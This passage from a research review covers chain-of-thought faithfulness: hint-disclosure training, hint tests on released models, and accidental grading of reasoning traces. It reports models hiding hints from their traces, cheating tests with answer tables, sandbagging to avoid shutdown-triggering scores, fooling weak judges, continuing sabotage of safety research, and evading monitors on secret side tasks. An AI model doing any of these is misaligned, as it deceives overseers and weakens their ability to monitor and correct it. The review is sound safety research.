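Hase and Potts also tried reinforcement learning alone, with eight attempts per question and no rewriting. It took more than ten hours to reach a g-mean of 78%, while the version with rewriting took two, so rewriting was five times as efficient in terms of time. On new kinds of hint, the version with rewriting reached 81%, while reinforcement learning alone levelled off at about 67%.

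The gradient argument predicts a gap like this, because rewriting supplies disclosures that the model would seldom write by itself. The advantage depends on the rewrites succeeding. Nearly all of them did for hints, but no more than about 80% did for the related questions, so Hase and Potts combined rewriting with 16 attempts per question there.

Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it nearly unchanged at 133. A model can evidently disclose hints much more often without writing more, which fits the finding that shorter traces don't always disclose less.

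### Reasoning that other models can finish

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, rewarded a model for reasoning that other models could continue. The model being trained, called the speaker, wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. The researchers cut the trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three other models, called listeners, each completed all three partial traces. The speaker earned a point for each listener answer that matched its own, up to nine.

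The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems. To test disclosure, the researchers added a hint and looked at the answers that changed. The last two columns show how much the model's accuracy depends on its trace, which the researchers tested by cutting the trace short or inserting mistakes. Higher scores mean greater dependence.

| Training | Correct answers | Mentions the hint | Dependence, trace cut short | Dependence, mistakes inserted |
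|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Listener reward | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Both rewards together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reward for mentioning the hint | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Listener reward, then fine-tuning on answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Training on either the listener reward or the reward for correct answers improved what that reward measured and worsened what the other measured. Training on the sum of the two gave less accurate answers and fewer mentions of the hint than no training at all, and the correctness part of the reward stopped rising during training. One possible reason is that the listener reward favors agreement even when the model and its listeners are all wrong, so an obvious but wrong answer can score higher than a right answer that is hard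 to follow. Sivakumaran and colleagues avoided this conflict by training with the listener reward first, then fine-tuning the model on correct answers with the trace's tokens left out of the training loss.

The gains in disclosure are modest. On the smallest set of 120 questions, the combined method raised mentions from 56.7% to 59.3%, a difference of at most about three answers. The researchers detected mentions by keyword search, which can count a denial as a mention.

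Directly rewarding the model for mentioning the hint increased mentions the most, but it also made the model's answers less accurate and less dependent on its written reasoning. This model would rank as the most faithful in the table if judged by a hint test alone.

### A reward that missed its target

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded a model for depending on its own reasoning and found no measurable gain. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time. The reward was

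r = c × (1 + 0.3 × d)

where c is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and d is 1 if the model decides differently when its trace is cut short. A right decision therefore earned 1, or 1.3 if it seemed to depend on the rest of the trace.

On a score that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, the model got 0.536 before training, 0.520 with a reward for right decisions alone, and 0.549 with the bonus. Scores varied by more than this between training runs with the same reward. The traces more often identified the right kind of reason for speaking (47% compared with 38%), but tests of whether the reasoning influenced the decision showed little change.

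Mendi and Bent argue that d measured the wrong thing, because cutting a trace short can change the model's decision whatever the missing sentences contained. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B almost always decides to speak, and shortening the trace pushes it towards that decision. When the researchers replaced the missing sentences with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. A model could therefore earn the bonus if its decision depended on an intact stretch of reasoning, even if its reasons weren't in the text.

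This explains why the bonus was unlikely to teach disclosure, but not why training had so little effect of any kind. The dependence that Mendi and Bent were rewarding didn't rise either, so the model doesn't seem to have exploited the loophole. Too little feedback may have contributed. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, and about 15 in 16 groups were like this. Larger and more varied groups reduced that to about 3 in 16, but the decisions still didn't improve. Mendi and Bent planted no cue, so their results are evidence about how to design a reward, but provide little evidence about omission itself.

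### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, increased disclosure while rewarding only the answer. They did this by changing which parts of a response the model learns from. In ordinary training, the model can learn to copy a hint straight from the prompt into the answer. In CoT Gradient, the most consistent of their four variants, only the tokens of the trace contribute directly to parameter updates, which makes a hint more likely to reach the answer through the trace.

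They first trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems that each came with a professor's guess, which was right three times out of four. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but the guess seldom appeared in its traces. The guess appeared much more often with all four variants. But this measure counts any trace that contains the guessed number, including an invented calculation that ends in it.

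To test whether the number mattered, Jia and colleagues changed it in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, the prompt had more influence. With CoT Gradient and two other variants, the trace had about as much influence as the prompt, or more. The number written in the trace therefore affected the answer, but this still doesn't show that the trace identified the professor as the number's source.

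In a second task, Gemma 3 4B had to repair code and could cheat by writing a table of the answers that the visible tests expected. After ordinary training, the model often wrote such tables, but its traces almost never showed it planning one. With CoT Gradient, the model still cheated, but its traces usually showed how. Another variant, which blocks only the training signal that runs directly from the answer to the prompt, did no better than ordinary training, so learning to copy from the prompt can't be the only way a model comes to cheat without showing it in its trace.

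The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. Among the answers that followed a hint, disclosure fell during ordinary training but not during training with CoT Gradient. The two versions were equally accurate and followed hints about equally often. The fall under ordinary training is the opposite of what Xiong and colleagues mostly found in their two models, so rewarding answers doesn't seem to consistently raise or lower disclosure.

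### From cure to cause

Llama 3.1 8B almost never acknowledged using a hint, but training on about 3,400 examples changed that, even for kinds of hint that the examples didn't include. This shows that nothing in the model's design forced it to omit short, plainly visible hints.

Successfully training a model to disclose its reasons doesn't show that it omitted them because disclosure went unrewarded. The model might have learned the omission from worked solutions that never mention hints, or from raters who dislike admissions, and disclosure training could overcome the habit in either case.

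Comparisons that hold the reward constant are more informative. Turpin and colleagues gave three models the same reward, and how much each disclosed afterward depended on what it had learned before. Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed the training update, and disclosure rose. In both studies, rewarding the answer did not prevent disclosure, but models that already tended to omit their reasons kept doing so. Neither study shows where that tendency came from, because the models had already been through earlier stages of training. Researchers could investigate this by repeating one of those stages on two copies of a model with a single difference, such as adding reasoning traces that credit hints to the data one copy learns to imitate.

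Training a model to disclose its reasons may also change how it reaches its answer. Before training, a hint might slightly bias many steps of the reasoning without being mentioned. After training, the model may write that it will defer to the professor cited in the hint, and that sentence may then cause it to defer. The disclosure is then true of the trained model, but it doesn't reveal how the hint affected the original model.

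### Admissions that are false

Before reinforcement learning, the model that Turpin and colleagues had fine-tuned rarely made false admissions. In 97% of cases where a new kind of hint had no effect on its answer, the model did not claim that the hint had influenced it.

That restraint broke down later. Turpin and colleagues averaged the rate of correct restraint with the rate of disclosure, and the average peaked at 77% before falling to 57% as the model came to credit the hint almost every time. If it was disclosing 94% of real influences by then, it must have refrained in only about 20% of the cases where the hint had no influence. Few such cases remained, because the model followed nearly every hint, and the researchers expect a more realistic mixture of questions to prevent the problem.

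The model sometimes reported being influenced when there was no hint. On one question, it wrote that its "previous answer" was influencing it, although the prompt contained no earlier answer. On another, it reported a bias towards the first options it had considered. This second report might be an empty phrase learned in fine-tuning or an accurate description of a bias that nobody had planted. Reordering the options would help to tell which.

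Counterfactual simulation training discourages false admissions, but the simulator can't check the rest of the model's account of its reasoning. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and says she thinks the answer is no. In its trace, the trained model argues that eating it was wrong, then says it will adjust its answer to match her view. The answer did depend on her opinion, so the admission is true. But it is untested whether the model first reached its own verdict and then gave way, and the rewritten traces it learned from may have taught it to describe its reasoning that way.

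The reward can also make the model more suggestible, so that its admissions of relying on a hint become true. Hase and Potts gave traces five times the usual weight when the hint changed the answer, because those traces are the most useful to the simulator. They note that a higher weight can encourage the model to follow hints more often.

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty in a separate text. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a "confession", which a model writes after its answer to report whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. They argue that honesty is then the easiest way for the model to earn that reward, because showing how it cheated takes less work than defending a lie. In one experiment, a model learned to fool a weak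 judge about its answers, but its confessions to the same judge became almost entirely accurate about the failures.

After training, the model was more likely to admit clearly when it had misbehaved. False admissions were uncommon even before training. But on a test of deliberate underperformance, the confessions seemed to get worse. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a score that would have stopped its deployment. Monitors that read confessions were also often worse at detecting the influence of a hint than monitors that read the trace.

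## Released models and their training records

Most of the experiments so far changed one kind of training in a small model. A released model has been through every stage of training, usually with data that outsiders can't inspect. Tests of released models show which failures reach users, but are much weaker evidence about the training that caused them. The failures differ between models. Some traces omit a hint that changed the answer, while others include the hint but then give another reason for the answer.

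### Unmentioned and uncredited hints

Young's hint test on 12 open models measures only whether a trace credits the hint, so leaving the hint out and inventing a derivation both count as failures. Young also searched the traces and final answers for words connected with the hint, such as "professor", which helps separate the two. If a trace has none of these words, the model probably left the hint out. If it has some but doesn't give the hint as a reason, the model may have denied using the hint, or cited it as support for a conclusion supposedly reached another way.

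The table shows percentages of the answers that a hint changed, for eight of the models. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training, as Young lists it | Trace mentions the hint | Trace credits the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | RL | 97.8 | 89.9 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | RL | 93.0 | 84.9 | 0.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | RL and imitation | 89.6 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
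| Step-3.5-Flash | RL | 97.8 | 75.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL, including GRPO | 95.5 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | RL | 93.8 | 73.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | GRPO | 99.3 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | RL | 59.5 | 39.7 | 29.8 |

Qwen3.5-27B hardly ever left the hint out, but in about 31% of cases it mentioned the hint without crediting it. Those traces are the most likely to misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Seed-1.6-Flash didn't mention the hint in about 40% of cases and mentioned it without crediting it in about 20%. This split is rough because it assumes that both counts cover the same answers and that a trace can't credit a hint without using one of the words that count as a mention. The judge may also have missed credit that came late in a long trace. Young shortened traces to 4,000 characters for one panel of judges and may have done the same for this judge.

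Disclosure depended on the hint as well as the model. In their traces, models credited the hint in 35.5% of cases when it was a claim that they had picked the same answer in an earlier conversation, and in 53.9% when it was a quote from a professor. The rate was 69.9% for an answer key hidden in metadata, 77.7% for the answer an automatic grader expected, and 79.4% for an answer obtained through unauthorised access. The same trained model, Qwen3.5-27B, credited the professor 24.2% of the time and the grader 96.4%.

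Young suggests that deferring to someone is hard for models to acknowledge, whereas safety training encourages them to flag misconduct. The pattern counts against the simple idea that preference training removes embarrassing admissions, since using a stolen answer key is worse to admit than trusting a professor. But the wording of the hints may explain some of the pattern. The hint about unauthorised access includes an instruction to use the information, while a professor's opinion fits easily beside an ordinary argument for the same option.

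### Explanations after the answer

Across all 12 models, final answers mentioned the hint about 29% of the time, compared with 88% for traces. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter leaves out every reason, not just the hint. The gap does show how much readers miss when a company displays only the answer.

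Hao and colleagues planted a sentence in each trace that told the model to leave out an item, such as Einstein, and gave a reason. They then asked the model why the item was missing. DeepSeek-R1 seldom gave the planted reason. Qwen3-8B gave it even less often, in 1.0% of replies when the reason was extreme and 14.2% when it was mild. Qwen3-235B gave the extreme reason in 17.9% of replies and the mild one in 70.9%. Replies that left out the planted reason typically misrepresented why the item was missing.

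The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues appear to have averaged over all 100 samples for each question, including those in which the model still named the item. If Einstein is on the list, for example, the question of why he is missing has no true answer. With a mild reason, the model named the item in 43.6% of samples. If every disclosure came from the other 56.4%, the rate among those was 63% (35.3/56.4), rather than the reported 35.3%. For extreme reasons, the same correction only raises the rate from 5.1% to 6.9%.

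The models could detect the planted reason in at least some cases, because the private reasoning in one reply described a "highly unprofessional" instruction as a critical error. The position of the planted sentence also affected the model's explanation. When Hao and colleagues put it in the user's message instead of the trace, the model attributed the missing item to the user's request.

Preference training may have discouraged Qwen3-235B from giving the extreme reason, since it acts mainly on replies to users and raters would presumably dislike a reply that professes hatred of humans. The model's readiness to give the mild reason fits this explanation. But the extreme reason is unlike anything the model would normally write, so the model may instead treat it as an error. Separating these explanations would require running the same test on a version from before preference training. Hao and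 colleagues also found strong activity along directions in the activations that they associate with sycophancy and deception. This suggests the invented explanations resemble other false or flattering text, but it doesn't establish that the model intended to deceive.

### Failures without a planted cue

Both failures also occur when nobody has planted a hint or a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models gave contradictory answers to opposite questions and justified both. Their test catches an invented justification only when it leads to a contradiction, so a model that supports two consistent answers with made-up facts will pass. The lower rate they found for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct than for the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B is also poor evidence about the effect of later training, because the two models are separate releases.

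Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, may often omit a suspicion that someone is testing it. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, researchers who examined the model's internal activity found such a suspicion, absent from the trace, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests. An unstated suspicion is an omission in the sense used here only if it changed what the model did, so at most about 29% of these transcripts contained an omission of this kind.

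### Silent and rationalised overrides

Zahraei and colleagues tested whether models report what a document claims when they disagree with it. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the finding of a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made a claim it would reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The models had to reason and then summarise the document.

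This table classifies the traces for the documents whose claims the models would reject, in percent.

| What the trace does | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the claim neutrally, and the summary reports it | 17.6 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| Rationalised override: argues that the source is untrustworthy and declines to report the claim | 65.1 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Silent override: never discusses whether the claim is true | 3.2 | 13.4 | 7.8 |
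| Transparent override: calls the claim false and announces a correction | 11.8 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| Other failures | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

Most of GPT-4o's traces were faithful to the source. Among those that failed, silent override was the most common failure, accounting for about half. When Claude's traces failed, the departure from the source was usually open, at least to someone who compared the trace with the original instruction.

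Faithfulness here means reporting the source as assigned. A faithful summary can still come with a trace that misstates what led to it. Zahraei and colleagues' other results give some indirect evidence on whether the trace was accurate. When Claude summarised without reasoning first, it faithfully reported 99.0% of the claims it would accept and 66.7% of those it would reject. When it reasoned first, the figures fell to 42.4% and 10.3%. The reasoning seems to have changed what Claude did, even for true claims, so its stated suspicion of the documents may well have been a real reason. The suspicion was partly correct, since the researchers had invented the studies.

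Reasoning made hardly any difference for GPT-4o, which reported 78.6% of the rejected claims faithfully without it and 77.2% with it. We would expect this if the decision to alter a claim didn't depend on the written reasoning, in which case the trace omitted that decision. The comparison isn't a clean test for either model, because telling a model to reason changes the prompt as well as adding a trace.

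Rationalised override was also the main kind of unfaithful reasoning on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, appearing in as many as 38.4% of traces from an earlier Claude Sonnet model. Summaries that silently reversed the claim almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that informal posts assert their claims less forcefully, so models soften the claims instead of reversing them.

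### Four training recipes

Developers of open models publish outlines of their training, so readers can check which training pressures acted on the models' reasoning traces. The recipes for DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, MiniMax-M1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 have similar stages but treat the trace differently.

| Model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
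| DeepSeek-R1 | Traces based on R1-Zero's, filtered for readability | Rewards correct answers and use of the target language | The safety model reads the trace, but the helpfulness model doesn't |
| Qwen3 | Long traces, excluding guesswork, incomprehensible text and conclusions that contradict the answer | Uses difficult questions | About 20 kinds of task, with no statement of whether the models read the trace |
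| MiniMax-M1 | Long traces, with few published details | Rewards correct answers and the right format | The trace is under heavy pressure from a reward model |
| Kimi K2 | Examples of helpful, harmless and honest replies | Adds a severe length penalty | Used after reasoning training, with no statement of whether they read the reasoning |

Data filtering can shape a model's reasoning traces before any reinforcement learning. Qwen3's filter against guesswork might remove a trace that ends "I can't decide, so I'll go with the professor." The training data for a student model would then contain fewer such admissions. Another Qwen3 filter removes traces with a different fault, a conclusion that contradicts the answer. This mismatch grew during training in some vision-language models.

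DeepSeek filtered its traces twice. After the first round of reinforcement learning, it collected new traces, discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and used the rest for another round of imitation training. Each of these filters can change how often disclosures appear if traces that contain them tend to be longer or untidier, even though none targets disclosure.

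MiniMax found that its reward model gave higher scores to long traces and that the model in training learned to exploit this, so MiniMax recalibrated the reward model during training. Moonshot's token penalty had the opposite effect, leaving Kimi K2 with reasoning no longer than a paragraph. Going by the rewards alone, a token penalty should discourage long invented derivations, and a preference for length should encourage them. With a preference for length, an extra sentence crediting a hint also doesn't lower the reward.

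The published results can't test these predictions. Young tested DeepSeek-R1, but the Qwen and MiniMax models in that study came from other generations, and Kimi K2 was only one of the judges. Hao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but asked about planted reasons, not hints. Testing all four models in one study would still leave the important cells in the table blank. If Qwen3's reward models read its traces, its recipe is closer to MiniMax-M1's than it appears.

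### Traces exposed to Anthropic's rewards

In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's traces. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task). These episodes came from operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

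Anthropic doesn't know whether the exposure significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but it considers it plausible that there was some effect on the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. A reward program can receive a trace without using it, for example if it only checks the numbers in a finished spreadsheet. But in some cases a preference model received the traces, and it can respond to anything in them. Anthropic also selected some of its imitation data, which came from earlier models, using filters that could read the traces.

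In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes newer estimates, which Anthropic published in August, of the share of training episodes with exposed traces. The estimates are 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. thezvi treats these figures as lower bounds. Anthropic wrote that it had believed almost all the sources of exposure were gone, but then found more.

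Redwood Research points to two earlier incidents. Anthropic exposed traces while training Claude Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid doing so. A separate error affected less than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that checking 100 random inputs to the rewards would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of finding at least one was 1 − 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99.9%. The chance of catching the smaller error this way was below 1%. Redwood also suggests a more direct test that developers could automate, which is to change only the trace and see whether the reward changes.

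According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic believes the exposure substantially damaged monitorability in Mythos Preview but sees no evidence of greater unfaithfulness. The damage showed up in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. These findings would be consistent with traces that reveal less but don't contain more false statements. However, a more capable model might also be better at keeping a secret, regardless of how training affected its traces.

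Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. But when Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's mathematical reasoning with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it wasn't relying on a hidden code in the wording. Anthropic concludes that if a trace contains no legible discussion of a topic, the model probably isn't reasoning about that topic in many successive steps. A model can follow a professor's hint without such steps, so its trace could still omit the hint.

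Mythos Preview also produced outputs that contradicted its own reasoning traces. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describes a test in which the model takes over a task where someone has already begun to undermine safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its outputs were much more likely to be unfaithful to its reasoning than those of the other two models.

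The August estimate for Mythos Preview is about 25 times the one for Opus 4.6, but the exposed traces may not explain the difference. If a grader punishes a model for what it writes in the trace, the model should learn to write clean traces. Pressure on the output more naturally explains an output that contradicts a revealing trace. The models also differ in ability and in much else about their training.

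Redwood guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that accidental exposure of traces to graders isn't the main reason. It suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its trace and its reply, so training aimed at replies also shapes the trace. Another possible cause is imitation data in which models clearly did some reasoning without writing it down. Both explanations could hold even if no grader saw a trace.

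### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI made a similar mistake in some of its reinforcement learning, where the models that graded responses could read the reasoning traces. OpenAI discovered this after building a system to detect such grading and scanning earlier training runs with it. After investigating, it concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees and estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused.

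One piece of evidence is that access to traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Another is that the monitorability score that Guan and colleagues developed stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

These findings make a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely, but a narrow effect could go undetected. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example in which the model's trace mentioned a misaligned goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only then. That would be 0.015 × 0.001, or 15 attempts per million (the review gives 150 because of a multiplication error). The model could learn to leave out such goals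 while its traces otherwise stayed the same.

Tests about hints and patient records would not detect the resulting omission. Similarly, when Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for avoiding particular topics, most of its scores held up. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed misaligned goals or other concerning content.

A weak effect spread across many attempts could also go unnoticed. OpenAI compared a grader that could see traces with graders that couldn't, but even two graders that can't see traces may disagree when their prompts differ slightly. If they disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out an additional 1% of disagreement caused by the traces. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. In that case, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than most experiments on this kind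 of training use in total.

OpenAI addressed the question of scale with further experiments in which it deliberately graded traces. The properties it measured didn't change substantially, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the trace sounds. It is less convinced about rare disclosures of bad intentions, because different properties may respond to training at different speeds.

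Even in Redwood's example, the trace would probably still show a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. The main loss would be that researchers might miss evidence that the model had a bad goal. Redwood also thinks other causes may matter more than this small amount of grading. OpenAI sometimes trains new models to imitate the outputs of old ones, so a habit of omission can pass from one generation to the next even after the original error is gone.

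### Why comparing models can't isolate a cause

The simplest obstacle is that two models can get different overall scores even when they have the same disclosure rate for each kind of hint. Suppose both disclose hints at Young's average rates, 79.4% for unauthorised access and 53.9% for a professor. If unauthorised-access hints cause 80% of one model's changed answers and professor hints cause the other 20%, its overall rate is 74.3%. If the other model has the reverse proportions, its rate is 59.0%, a gap of 15 points that comes entirely from which hints the models follow.

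The choice of judge can reverse the apparent effect of model size, even on the same traces. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged them, Olmo 3.1 32B Think credited the hint more often than the smaller Olmo 3 7B Think, by 81.0% to 56.9%. With the method that first looked for key phrases, the smaller model was ahead, by 80.2% to 71.9%.

Young concludes that training and model family predict disclosure better than size does. In a linear fit, size explains only 7% of the variation between models, but the training labels are also poor predictors. Young lists plain reinforcement learning for both DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Seed-1.6-Flash, which had the highest and lowest disclosure rates. The label doesn't specify what the rewards were, whether graders read the traces or what the model imitated beforehand.

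Comparing successive models from one company removes some of these differences. DeepSeek's rate rose from 74.8% for R1 to 89.9% for V3.2-Speciale, and Alibaba's from 56.3% for QwQ-32B to 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. Young attributes this to better training, but a new generation can also change the pretraining data, architecture and rewards at the same time. Anthropic has also deliberately changed its training to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. A later Claude model might therefore disclose more despite greater accidental exposure, which would make the exposure look harmless in a comparison.

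The effect of one training stage can also depend on an earlier one. In the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, two models given the same reward had very different disclosure rates because they had first been trained to imitate different text, so no single figure describes the reward's effect on both. Comparing more released models adds less evidence than their number suggests, since some learn from traces written by others and inherit their habits.

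To isolate a cause, researchers need versions of a model that differ in only one respect. Zahraei and colleagues came close by following models through their stages of training. They measured how often a model faithfully reported claims it would accept and claims it would reject, then compared the two rates. For Tulu 3 70B, an open model with published intermediate versions, the gap was 4.2 points after imitation training and 31.2 after preference training. This comparison holds pretraining fixed but doesn't show which feature of the preference training mattered.

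They therefore ran part of the training themselves, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the safety examples from both stages only reduced the overall gap from 21.8 points to 20.2, although faithfulness on safety topics improved by 7.5 points. In another run, they repeated only preference training, with the pairs rebuilt so that the faithful summary of a disputed claim was always preferred. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than any difference between Claude and GPT-4o, but it concerns what the summaries report. The same experiment could show whether preference training causes silent overrides if researchers also classified the traces before and after the change.
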